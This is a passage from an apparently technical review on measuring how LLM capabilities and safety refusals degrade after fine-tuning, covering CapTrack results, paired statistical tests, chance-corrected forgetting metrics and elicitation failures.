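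The TyDiQA score rose by almost 10 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese and German tasks in the sequence may have helped, in which case TyDiQA was not really out-of-domain. Whether a benchmark is out-of-domain depends on the training data, so researchers who borrow a suite from an earlier paper need to check it against their own data.

The training data's answer format may also explain much of the GSM8K collapse. The answers in the sequence's two arithmetic tasks are numbers without working. Reasoning scores rose after the one task whose answers included explanations and fell after the others. When Wang and colleagues added written-out reasoning to the training answers, the model finished 12.7 points higher on GSM8K than with ordinary training.

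Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with the original model's on instruction following and safety. Instruction following declined markedly under all three training methods they tried. On safety, GPT-4 rated most pairs of answers as ties, and Wang and colleagues conclude that training on general tasks leaves safety largely unaffected. Their safety test is a narrow basis for that conclusion because it consists of 178 prompts about hateful speech, and the results of later studies with broader tests contradict it.

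### CapTrack: what a model can do, will do and how it does it

Thede and colleagues compare 13 earlier studies of forgetting. Nine tested knowledge, two tested instruction following, and none tested answer style, tool use or multi-turn conversations. Their evaluation suite, CapTrack, covers all five. It draws on 28 existing benchmarks, several of them modified, and sorts the results into three groups.

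- **CAN** covers what the model can do when prompted well: knowledge and skills, reasoning, use of information in the prompt, faithfulness to sources, and robustness to rephrased questions, unfamiliar domains and other languages.
- **WILL** covers what the model does by default: whether it answers or refuses, how much of the relevant information it gives, and how long and how heavily formatted its answers are.
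- **HOW** covers the way it carries out instructions: obeying constraints, producing valid output formats, calling tools, keeping commitments across turns, handling long documents and citing sources.

Every result is a percentage change from the starting model's score. Thede and colleagues call a drop of less than 1% no forgetting, 1–5% minor, 5–10% moderate, 10–20% major and more than 20% catastrophic. Relative drops make the same loss in points look worse for a model that started lower. The 20% threshold for "catastrophic" is also well below the 50% threshold in *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds*.

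Thede and colleagues trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. In their lead example, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model improved after legal training by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on IFEval. But its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4% and its verbosity by 4.3%. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have concluded that the model had lost nothing. The model also gained little from the training, since its score on LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks, changed by less than 1% under each of the three training recipes.

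SFT did the most damage. On legal data, the changes after SFT, averaged over the models in each family, included:

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Coverage of relevant information | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Verbosity | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

Knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mainly in mathematics and code, but stayed stable for Qwen. Multilingual robustness fell by as much as 29.4% for Llama. Performance in multi-turn conversations fell by 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma. Use of long documents hardly changed in any model family.

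DPO caused much smaller losses than SFT. When Thede and colleagues matched the two methods for amount of data, domain mix, learning rate and batch size, the average change was −2.7% with DPO and −12.7% with SFT. Running DPO after SFT also reversed some of the losses. Llama's deficit in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage rose from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above it. Thede and colleagues leave open whether such recoveries are genuine or come from superficial changes such as padding.

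A language model scores 14 of CapTrack's 52 metrics, so those results depend on the judge. When Thede and colleagues repeated the scoring with other judges, the measured changes varied by a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. That is small compared with most of the changes in the table, but large enough to make it hard to tell minor forgetting from none.

### Whether narrow data is to blame

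Thede and colleagues also tested whether specialized data causes more forgetting than general data. They trained the three mid-sized models on samples from Tülu 3, a broad collection of instructions and preferences. The samples matched the legal data in size. General data had no consistent advantage. It caused slightly more forgetting in mathematics and reasoning and further weakened refusals of unsafe requests, but it better preserved robustness to rephrasing and valid output formats.

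This comparison is weakened because half of the legal SFT examples were themselves general. Thede and colleagues partly addressed this in a second experiment by removing the general examples, and again some abilities fared better and others worse.

A drop in scores after legal training therefore may not be caused by the legal content. Further training on any answers the model didn't write may change how it responds, so to attribute a drop to narrow data, a study needs a control run on the same amount of general data. The control would also help in choosing a benchmark suite. The losses in these experiments are not confined to the abilities that seem furthest from the target task, so testing only those could miss some of the losses.

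### How many abilities a suite needs to cover

CapTrack takes a lot of resources to run, and a smaller suite would be enough if abilities rose and fell together. The evidence for this is conflicting. Thede and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of capabilities across their models, domains and training methods. The correlation was weaker than 0.3 for 67% of pairs, and the median strength was 0.21. Only 5% of pairs were highly correlated. Joshi and colleagues did a similar calculation for their nine categories and found that most were strongly correlated.

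The likeliest explanation is that the two studies varied different things. Suppose the drop on benchmark $j$ is roughly

$$d_j = s\,v_j$$

where $s$ is the strength of the training and $v_j$ is how vulnerable that ability is in a given model trained in a given way. Joshi and colleagues took one model and one target task at a time and varied the settings, with learning rates from gentle to destructive. This mostly changes $s$, so all the drops grow and shrink together. Three runs might lower MMLU by 0.2, 0.5 and 1 points and IFEval by 5, 12.5 and 25. The correlation is then perfect, although one ability is 25 times as vulnerable as the other.

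Thede and colleagues kept the settings fixed for each method and varied the model, the domain and the method, all of which affect $v_j$. Their correlations between abilities are high only if whatever makes one ability vulnerable also makes the other vulnerable, which is often not the case. For example, SFT shortened Llama's and Gemma's answers by similar amounts but harmed Llama's instruction following much more than Gemma's.

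Joshi and colleagues' results support this reading. They compare SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model learns from its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. After bar-exam training, IFEval fell by about 23 points with both methods, while MATH fell by 19 points with SFT and only 2 with SDFT. The model and data were the same, so whether the two abilities declined together depended on the training method.

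The suites probably contribute as well, since CapTrack includes answer length, formatting and citation habits, which have no counterpart in the nine categories. Training strength also matters in another way. CapTrack's training was mild, with one pass through the data at a low learning rate. When true changes are small, chance variation makes up more of each measured change and weakens the correlations. Joshi and colleagues' sweep included some disastrous runs, and a few of these can produce a high correlation almost by themselves, particularly with the Pearson coefficient they used. Thede and colleagues used Spearman's, which compares ranks and is less sensitive to extremes. Running CapTrack on a single model across a wide range of learning rates would show how much each of these factors matters.

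A small suite can be good enough for choosing training settings. Joshi and colleagues tested every combination of three of their nine categories (84 in total) to see which would have led them to the same settings as the full suite. On a chemistry task, 23 combinations did so for both SFT and SDFT. They then used one of these (MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest, a test of refusing harmful requests) on the bar exam and a tool-use task, where it again led to the same settings as all nine categories.

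The same trio is less reliable for comparing methods. On the bar exam, the average drop is 9.9 points for SFT and 5.4 for SDFT on the full suite, but 10.5 and 2.9 on the trio. The trio makes SDFT's advantage look about 70% larger, mainly because it leaves out IFEval, where SDFT did as badly as SFT. A developer can reasonably use a few calibrated tests to choose among many runs of one recipe, but needs a broad suite to compare methods or model families.

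A benchmark suite of any size stops being an independent test of a model once it has guided that model's training. *Thomson* (2026) used CapTrack to monitor forgetting during training and kept other benchmarks, not used in development, for the final evaluation. The paper describes forgetting in current large models as a slow erosion of particular abilities instead of a sudden collapse. Such erosion is easy to miss with a handful of familiar tests.

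### Safety behaviour as part of stability

A model that stops refusing dangerous requests has lost stability, and knowledge tests can fail to detect the loss. In the bar-exam run, MMLU fell by 0.2 points and the WildGuardTest score by 12. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small Llama model fine-tuned on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's score on a medical exam fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of HarmBench's harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

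Fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in two models, though less than harmful data did. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical explanation in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They argue that safety behaviour depends on a few sensitive directions in weight space, and that training on an unrelated task may avoid these directions at first, but the curvature of the training loss bends its path towards them. Under their assumptions, the early damage grows at least with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training could multiply the damage by 16. If so, a short trial run is a poor guide to the safety of the full run.

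The effect varies between models and over the course of training. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and finds one consistently safer and three others less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested each version with 1,840 harmful prompts. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then declined. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, one smaller model was safer and the smallest was less safe, so a developer can't infer the direction of the change from the data alone.

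A safety score can fall because a model has lost the ability to answer coherently, even if it hasn't become more harmful. Models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions sometimes replied to safety prompts with a single letter or word. The automated judge labeled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. Safety scores should therefore be paired with a check on coherence.

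Safety results also depend on whether judges score refusals or the harmfulness of answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that these two measures do not agree well. A refusal test may fail a model that declines to give instructions but explains the risks and points to help. A model that refuses everything also gets a perfect score on a refusal test that uses only harmful prompts. Adding harmless prompts that sound alarming would expose this.

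### Forgetting or intended change

Some changes in behaviour are improvements. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) notes that harmless fine-tuning can reduce over-refusal, which means refusing acceptable requests. Few developers would call it forgetting if a contract assistant stopped refusing to discuss a clause about weapons exports, but giving instructions for making weapons would be an unintended change. The same training might cause both, and a single refusal rate over all prompts would not distinguish them.

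Verbosity is harder to classify. Thede and colleagues count shorter answers as drift, but acknowledge that a law firm may want them and that many models with altered habits keep their underlying competence. Their coverage scores help to distinguish a change of style from a loss of useful content. After legal SFT, Llama's and Gemma's answers became more than a third shorter and contained 14% and 19% less of the relevant information, respectively. The models left out some content that a user would have wanted, so they did not just become more concise. If coverage had held steady, the shorter answers would have been a change of style, and perhaps a welcome one.

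CapTrack's largest single drop is also open to dispute. To see how models handle incomplete requests, Thede and colleagues took long prompts that ended in a question, cut off the last 100 tokens, including the question, and measured how often the model attempted a response instead of refusing. Gemma's score fell by 54.9% after SFT, well into the catastrophic band. Refusing is unhelpful if the user forgot to paste the question, but it may be better than answering a question the user didn't ask.

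Whoever will use the model should judge which changes are acceptable, and their judgement is more credible if they make it before training. The company with the contract model could decide that answers may become shorter if they still cover as much, that refusals of harmful requests must not decrease, and that refusals of harmless ones should. Without such a list, it is easy to call every unwelcome change an adaptation after seeing the results.

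## What do average scores hide, and how much of a change is noise?

A benchmark score is an average, so a steady score can hide losses. Suppose the contract company's knowledge benchmark has 500 questions. The starting model answered 300 of them correctly (60%), and the fine-tuned model answers 290 (58%). The fine-tuned model may have lost 10 correct answers and gained none, or lost 60 and gained 50. In the second case, 110 of the 500 results have changed, and the two-point drop understates the loss for a user who relied on the 60 lost answers.

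Harmon and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing the two models question by question. Let $a_i^{\mathrm{pre}}$ be 1 if the starting model gets question $i$ right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let $a_i^{\mathrm{post}}$ be the same for the fine-tuned model. On a test of $N$ questions, forgetting $F$ is the share that turn from right to wrong, and backward transfer $\mathrm{BT}$ is the share that turn from wrong to right:

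$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i^{\mathrm{pre}}\,(1-a_i^{\mathrm{post}})\qquad \mathrm{BT}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-a_i^{\mathrm{pre}})\,a_i^{\mathrm{post}}$$

Each product is 1 for a question that changed in that direction and 0 for every other question.

The ordinary drop in accuracy is $F-\mathrm{BT}$. In the example, accuracy drops by 2 points in both cases, but $F$ is 2% in the first and 12% in the second.

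A small change in the average score can hide large changes in both directions. When Harmon and colleagues compared the base 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with its instruction-tuned version, the average score rose by only about one point, but forgetting was 8.0% and backward transfer 8.9%, averaged over eight groups of benchmarks. Both percentages are corrected for lucky guesses, so how much of the 8% forgetting is real depends on how well that correction works.

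### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a model can pick the right answer by chance before fine-tuning and a wrong one afterwards. The question then counts as forgotten, even though the earlier correct answer didn't reflect knowledge.

Harmon and colleagues estimate these false cases from a simple picture in which the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. Wrong answers then come only from guesses, and each guess is wrong with probability $(k-1)/k$. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there is on average one lucky one, so a model with accuracy $\bar a$ owes this share of its score to luck:

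$$x=\frac{1-\bar a}{k-1}$$

A model that scores 80% on a four-option test gets 20% wrong, so it guesses another 6.7% correctly and really knows 73.3%. To estimate how many lucky answers later turn wrong, Harmon and colleagues multiply $x$ by the fine-tuned model's error rate, then subtract the result from the raw count:

$$F_{\mathrm{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar a^{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\mathrm{post}})\qquad F_{\mathrm{true}}=\max(F-F_{\mathrm{chance}},\,0)$$

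The correction for backward transfer is the same number, so the corrected figures still differ by exactly the drop in accuracy unless one of them is clipped at zero.

A model can't forget what it never knew, so Harmon and colleagues also report ceilings. The most a model can forget is the share it knew before, and the most it can have gained is the share it knows afterwards:

$$F_{\max}=\max\left(\frac{k\,\bar a^{\mathrm{pre}}-1}{k-1},\,0\right)\qquad \mathrm{BT}_{\max}=\max\left(\frac{k\,\bar a^{\mathrm{post}}-1}{k-1},\,0\right)$$

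The ceilings help compare subjects that a model knew unequally well. A 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained for programming forgot similar amounts on language questions (21.2%) and the liberal arts (19.4%), but the ceilings were 48.3% and 73.0%. It therefore lost 44% of what it knew about language and 27% of what it knew in the liberal arts.

The method assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among all the options, and that its guesses before and after fine-tuning are independent. Both assumptions are doubtful. On a four-option question, a model that can rule out two of the three wrong options guesses right half the time, and a model that has firmly learned a wrong answer gives it every time.

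### Does the correction work?

Harmon and colleagues illustrate the correction with a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. They take raw forgetting to be 10%, which means that no answers went from wrong to right, and give a corrected figure of about 6%. But the formula gives 8%. The lucky share is 0.20/3, or 6.7%, and multiplying it by the later error rate of 30% gives 2%, which is then subtracted from the 10%. The 6% figure appears in both the October 2025 paper and the version published at ICLR 2026.

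A more serious problem is that the formula can show forgetting when nothing has been forgotten. For example, a model might score 80% on four-option questions both before and after fine-tuning, knowing the same 73.3% of answers and guessing independently each time on the other 26.7%. Each guessed question has a 1/4 × 3/4 chance of going from right to wrong, so guessing alone moves 5% of all questions from right to wrong and another 5% the other way. The formula subtracts only 0.067 × 0.20, or 1.3%, so the remaining 3.7% looks like forgetting.

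The formula is wrong because it uses the average error rate. When the model has guessed a question correctly, its next guess at that question still has a 75% chance of being wrong, well above the 20% error rate for the whole test. The table compares this unchanged model with one that forgets some answers, learns no new ones and also makes new guesses.

| Share of all questions | Unchanged, 80% both times | Forgets, from 80% to 70% |
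|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Wrong to right | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Subtracted from each | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Corrected forgetting | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Corrected backward transfer | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Answers really forgotten | 0% | 13.3% |
| Answers really learned | 0% | 0% |

In the second case, the forgetting figure is nearly right only because two errors offset each other. The formula removes too few lucky guesses and misses forgotten questions that the model later guesses correctly. The 3% backward transfer is not real.

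If guesses are independent each time and uniform over the $k$ options, the item-by-item results give a better estimate of false losses. A question guessed both times is wrong twice with probability $(k-1)^2/k^2$ and goes from right to wrong with probability $(k-1)/k^2$. The expected number of false losses is therefore the number of questions answered wrongly both times, divided by $k-1$. For the unchanged model, that is 15%/3, or 5%, which is exactly the amount to remove. But this estimate subtracts too much for a model that repeats its mistakes, because it also counts questions the model gets wrong both times through a firm misconception.

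Real models often seem to repeat their earlier answers rather than guess afresh. Harmon and colleagues tested INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that they suspect changed little in its final training. Its corrected forgetting was 1.3% and its backward transfer 1.4%. Given its ceiling of 79%, both figures would have been about 3% if it had guessed afresh on four-option questions. The same calculation for the instruction-tuned Qwen model gives about 4%, so even on this pessimistic assumption, guessing explains only about half of the 8% it appeared to forget.

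A small spread between repeated runs doesn't rule out noise. INTELLECT-2's measured forgetting was 1.3% with a standard deviation of 0.1, but random changes could produce a result that consistent if they turned about the same share of answers from right to wrong in every run.

As a check, Harmon and colleagues calculated a stricter measure, which counts a question as forgotten only if two runs of the starting model got it right and two runs of the fine-tuned model got it wrong. For the unchanged model in the table, this measure would be 1.1% instead of 3.7%. They found that the two measures were highly correlated across benchmarks and showed the same overall trends. This supports using the correction to compare benchmarks or training methods. It is weaker evidence that the corrected figures themselves are accurate, because figures that were always three points too high would still correlate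 perfectly with the true ones.

A more direct check is to run the starting model twice and count the questions whose results differ between the two runs. This method doesn't require assumptions about guessing, and it also works for tests with open-ended answers. Running the fine-tuned model twice is also worthwhile, since training can make a model's answers more or less consistent.

### Where the noise comes from

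Guessing is an extreme case of something more general. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If $p_i$ is the chance that it gets question $i$ right, the variance of a single question's score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes data noise from prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, because another equally good set might have been easier or harder for the model. Prediction noise comes from randomness in the model's answers.

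Two models that both average 80% can have very different mixtures of prediction noise and data noise. One always gets the same 80% of questions right, so it has no prediction noise and its score is the same on every run. The other has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, so it has no data noise and its score changes from run to run. On 500 questions, both scores have a standard error of 1.8 points. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way.) Repeated runs on the same questions would show the uncertainty in the second model's score but not in the first's.

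Prediction noise is worst on small tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, one extra correct answer raises the score by more than 3 points. The highest figures are puzzling, because if the answers to 30 questions are independent, the score's true standard deviation can't exceed about 9 points. Either those figures describe the gap between good and bad runs, or something affected many questions at once.

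Scores vary less on a larger test. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and two fine-tuned versions of it five times each on 200 tasks and found standard deviations of 1 to 3 points.

Training is random too. The seed determines things like the order of the examples, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model with LoRA to reason in Greek, using three seeds. Changing the seed affected benchmark scores more than any change to the data or recipe that the paper tested, but all three models reasoned entirely in Greek. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with RL. Across three seeds, the standard deviations were about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.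 Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If scores are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 1 point is compatible with a true value from 0.5 to 6.

How much the training seed matters therefore depends on the question. The contract company wants to know whether its own model has got worse, and it can find out by testing that model thoroughly. A researcher who says that SFT causes more forgetting than RL is making a claim about methods, and needs several training runs of each, however many test questions they use. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, and on one question-answering benchmark found more statistically significant differences than chance would produce, which means the seed had caused real differences between the models.

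The prompt can also shift a score, and unlike the other sources of error, it may shift it in the same direction every time. Harmon and colleagues first tested some specialized coding models with a bare chat prompt and saw substantial forgetting. Much of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples, because the models had been putting their answers inside code. Adding questions or runs would have made the measurement more precise without correcting this error. Testing the original and fine-tuned models with several reasonable prompts at least shows whether the conclusion depends on the wording.

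### Comparing the same questions before and after

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models by the difference in their scores on each question. The usual method treats the two overall scores as if they came from different tests. If both models tend to miss the same questions, taking the differences cancels out the difficulty of those questions and reduces the uncertainty without additional testing.

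For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error of the drop depends only on the questions that changed:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{F+\mathrm{BT}-(F-\mathrm{BT})^2}{N}}$$

Suppose 10% of the answers on a 500-question test switch between right and wrong after fine-tuning, about half in each direction. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then $\sqrt{0.10/500}$, or 1.4 points. Treating the two scores as independent samples at 80% accuracy would give 2.5 points, because it assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated. In that case, 32% of the answers would be right for one model and wrong for the other.

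If a study publishes no item-by-item results, readers can estimate the noise in a score difference with a rule of thumb from Wang. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models with similar scores, the paired standard error of the difference is roughly the ordinary standard error of one model's score, which is 1.8 points at 80% on 500 questions. A fine-tuned model's answers may well match its starting model's more closely than two unrelated models' answers match each other, so the rule will often overestimate the noise in this comparison.

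McNemar's test uses the same counts to ask whether a drop could be chance. It ignores the questions that didn't change. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, each changed question would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ questions lost and $c$ gained, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual under chance alone. When few questions change, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. (Wang describes this exact version under its other name, the sign test.)

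Suppose that, on a 500-question test, the contract model now misses 35 questions it used to get right and gets 15 right that it used to miss, so its score falls from 80% to 76%. Fifty coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about 0.7% of the time, so the loss is probably real. Comparing only the two percentages, without tracking which answers changed, gives a probability of about 13%, and a researcher might dismiss the same loss as noise.

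McNemar's test cannot detect changes that balance out. A model that loses 50 correct answers and gains 50 gets a $z$ of zero, although a fifth of its results have changed. To judge whether that is unusual, the company has to compare it with how much two runs of the starting model differ. If those runs also differ on 100 questions, fine-tuning may have changed nothing, but if they differ on only 20, it has probably changed what the model can do.

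### How much testing is enough

A test can also be too small to find a loss that matters. Miller gives the number of questions needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ in 80% of cases, while raising a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is none. With one answer per question and a share $q$ of answers changing, the formula is approximately

$$N\approx\frac{7.85\,q}{\delta^2}$$

If 10% of answers change, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 870 questions. Miller's example, with slightly different assumptions, gives 969. Detecting a 1-point drop takes about 7,850 questions. MMLU has that many, but most benchmarks don't. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so it can reliably detect only drops of about 7 points or more.

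Studies that report no forgetting often have this limit. The FORM code study found a drop of 1.5 points on 200 GSM8K problems. If 10% of the answers switched between right and wrong, the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 6. To show that a model has kept an ability, researchers should decide before testing how large a loss they would accept, then check that the whole interval lies below that loss.

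When a benchmark can't be made longer, asking each question several times helps. Averaging over $K$ answers divides the prediction noise by $K$ and leaves the data noise alone. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang's estimates for HumanEval show how the two techniques combine:

| Comparison of typical models on HumanEval | Smallest difference that counts as significant |
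|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

If fine-tuning lowers a model's chance of success by the same small amount on every question, collecting enough answers per question will make the drop statistically significant. Whether the drop matters still depends on its size.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, and at zero the model always picks its most probable token. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove prediction noise unless the model will be used at that lower temperature, because doing so tends to turn prediction noise into data noise. Wang found this pattern on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code. Data noise was the larger part of the total at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was the larger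 part at 0.8, but the total was about the same.

Testing at temperature zero can also make a tiny shift in probability look like forgetting. If fine-tuning lowers a model's probability of choosing the right option on a true-or-false question from 51% to 49%, the model goes from always right to always wrong on that question, which then counts as forgotten. On multiple-choice tests that need no written reasoning, researchers can avoid this problem by scoring the probability of the right option directly.

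All these calculations treat questions as independent, which they often aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The same problem arises when a benchmark translates each question into ten languages or includes several rewordings of one prompt. Treating each group of related questions as the unit of analysis corrects for this.

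### How clipping turns noise into forgetting

The standard error of an ordinary average shrinks as a study adds benchmarks. If the contract company's four benchmarks each have 500 questions and a standard error of 1.4 points, their average has a standard error of 0.7 points. The 4.5-point drop in the average is far outside the noise, but the 2-point loss on the knowledge benchmark could be noise.

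A clipped mean, which counts every improvement as zero, behaves differently. If a model's abilities haven't changed and the measured drop varies normally around zero with standard error $\sigma$, the expected clipped drop is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,d)]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

With a standard error of 1.4 points, noise alone produces about 0.6 points of apparent forgetting on average. Adding more benchmarks of the same size makes the estimate less variable, but its average stays at about 0.6. Benchmarks with fewer questions show more apparent forgetting from noise. On HumanEval, if 10% of answers change, the standard error is 2.5 points and the apparent forgetting is about 1 point.

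The bias shrinks as the true loss grows. With the same 1.4-point standard error, a true loss of 1 point has an expected clipped value of 1.2, and a true loss of 5 points is almost unaffected. Clipping therefore matters most when a study compares methods that all cause very little forgetting. In such a comparison, the method tested on fewer questions, or with fewer answers per question, tends to look worse.

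Reporting the largest single decline makes the problem worse. If the model is unchanged and the standard error is 1.4 points, the largest of five independent drops averages 1.6 points, and the largest of 20 averages 2.6. Similarly, a researcher who tests an unchanged model on 20 independent benchmarks, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant change. Dividing the threshold by the number of benchmarks keeps the overall risk of a false positive near 5%, but more real losses go undetected.

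Item-by-item forgetting is also a clipped mean. It can be written as

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\,a_i^{\mathrm{pre}}-a_i^{\mathrm{post}})$$

which discards improvements on single questions instead of whole benchmarks. A single question is the noisiest test there is, so chance has its largest effect here: 5 points for the unchanged four-option model, compared with 0.6 for a clipped benchmark score. This also affects how to read one of Harmon and colleagues' arguments for their method. They compare it with the ordinary drop clipped at zero and find that counting items uncovers more forgetting, which they call genuine. But the raw item count can never be smaller than the clipped drop, whether the extra changes are real or random, so finding more is not in itself evidence that the model has lost more.

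Only the item count can detect knowledge being replaced rather than lost, but its baseline has to be measured. A study can do this by running the starting model a second time and analyzing that run in the same way as the fine-tuned model's, with the same prompts and number of answers. If the second run shows 4% item-by-item forgetting and a clipped drop of 0.6 points, similar figures for a fine-tuned model are no evidence of forgetting.

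## Is the ability gone, or has the model stopped showing it?

The contract company's model fell from 40% to 36% on code, and a real drop like this can have more than one cause. Fine-tuning may have overwritten weights that the model needs for some programs, in which case the ability is gone. Or the weights may still hold the ability, but the benchmark's prompt no longer brings it out. This would be a failure of elicitation, the process of getting a model to show an ability it has.

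The two explanations predict different results when researchers test the model further:

| Test | If the ability is gone | If the model has stopped showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Use a clearer prompt or add worked examples | The score stays low | The score recovers |
| Probe the activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer | The information is missing | The information is still there |
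| Retrain briefly on some of the old material | Only the retrained items come back | Other old items come back too |

Both can be true of one model, which may have lost some facts for good and merely stopped giving others.

### Right answers that the marking program misses

Sometimes the model gives the right answer but the benchmark marks it wrong, as with the coding models that put their answers inside code. Harmon and colleagues told every model to end its reply to a multiple-choice question with a line giving the letter of its choice, but when the options were numbers, some models trained on code gave the number instead. If option B is 56, a reply of "56" is correct, but a program that searches for a letter marks it wrong, and the question counts as forgotten.

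Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that the forgetting they measured in these models depends heavily on how the program extracts answers. The Nemotron coding models often put their answers inside Python code, so the estimate that one of them lost 44% of its knowledge about language may be partly due to the program failing to extract some answers.

A study can show how much unreadable replies affect a score by reporting the share of replies that the scoring program could read. If that share is $e$ and accuracy among the readable replies is $a$, the score is $e \times a$, because unreadable replies count as wrong. Suppose a model scores 70% before fine-tuning, with every reply readable. Afterwards it is still right in 70% of readable replies, but only 80% of its replies are readable, so its score falls to 56%. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 56%, if every unreadable reply is wrong,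 to 76%, if they are all right, so the 14-point drop doesn't show that the model knows less.

Answers in the wrong format are still evidence that the model follows instructions less well, which matters if a customer's software has to read the replies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* tracks this problem separately from accuracy. After SFT, 24% of a Greek reasoning model's answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for. RL with verifiable rewards cut that share to 2.5%.

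### Inferring the wrong task

A model can also give a readable answer to the wrong task. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, ICLR 2024) proposes this explanation for apparent forgetting. Prompts often don't specify the kind of task, so the model has to infer it from the text. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary, the paper finds that fine-tuning skews this inference and does not erase capabilities.

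A simplified way to write the idea is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_t p(t\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,t)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer and $t$ runs over the tasks that the prompt might be setting. Fine-tuning can change the first factor, the probability of each task, and leave the second alone. For example, suppose the chat model always treated word problems about rent as arithmetic and got 90% of them right. After training on contracts, it treats three quarters of them as requests to draft a clause, and then gives the right figure only 10% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10%, or 30%, although it is as good at arithmetic as ever.

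If this is what happened, a prompt that makes the task clear should restore the score. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kotha and colleagues as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They thought it implausible that a little new training could erase what much more earlier training had built. They proposed that performance on a task depends on both underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task, and that new training often damages only the alignment.

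In one experiment on safety training, a small amount of fine-tuning reduced a chat model's score on a test of resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. This is weak evidence that the original safety training had survived, because refusing is a simple behaviour that ten examples might teach from scratch.

Zheng and colleagues' controlled experiment is more convincing. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of them and then trained it to answer questions about the same people. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

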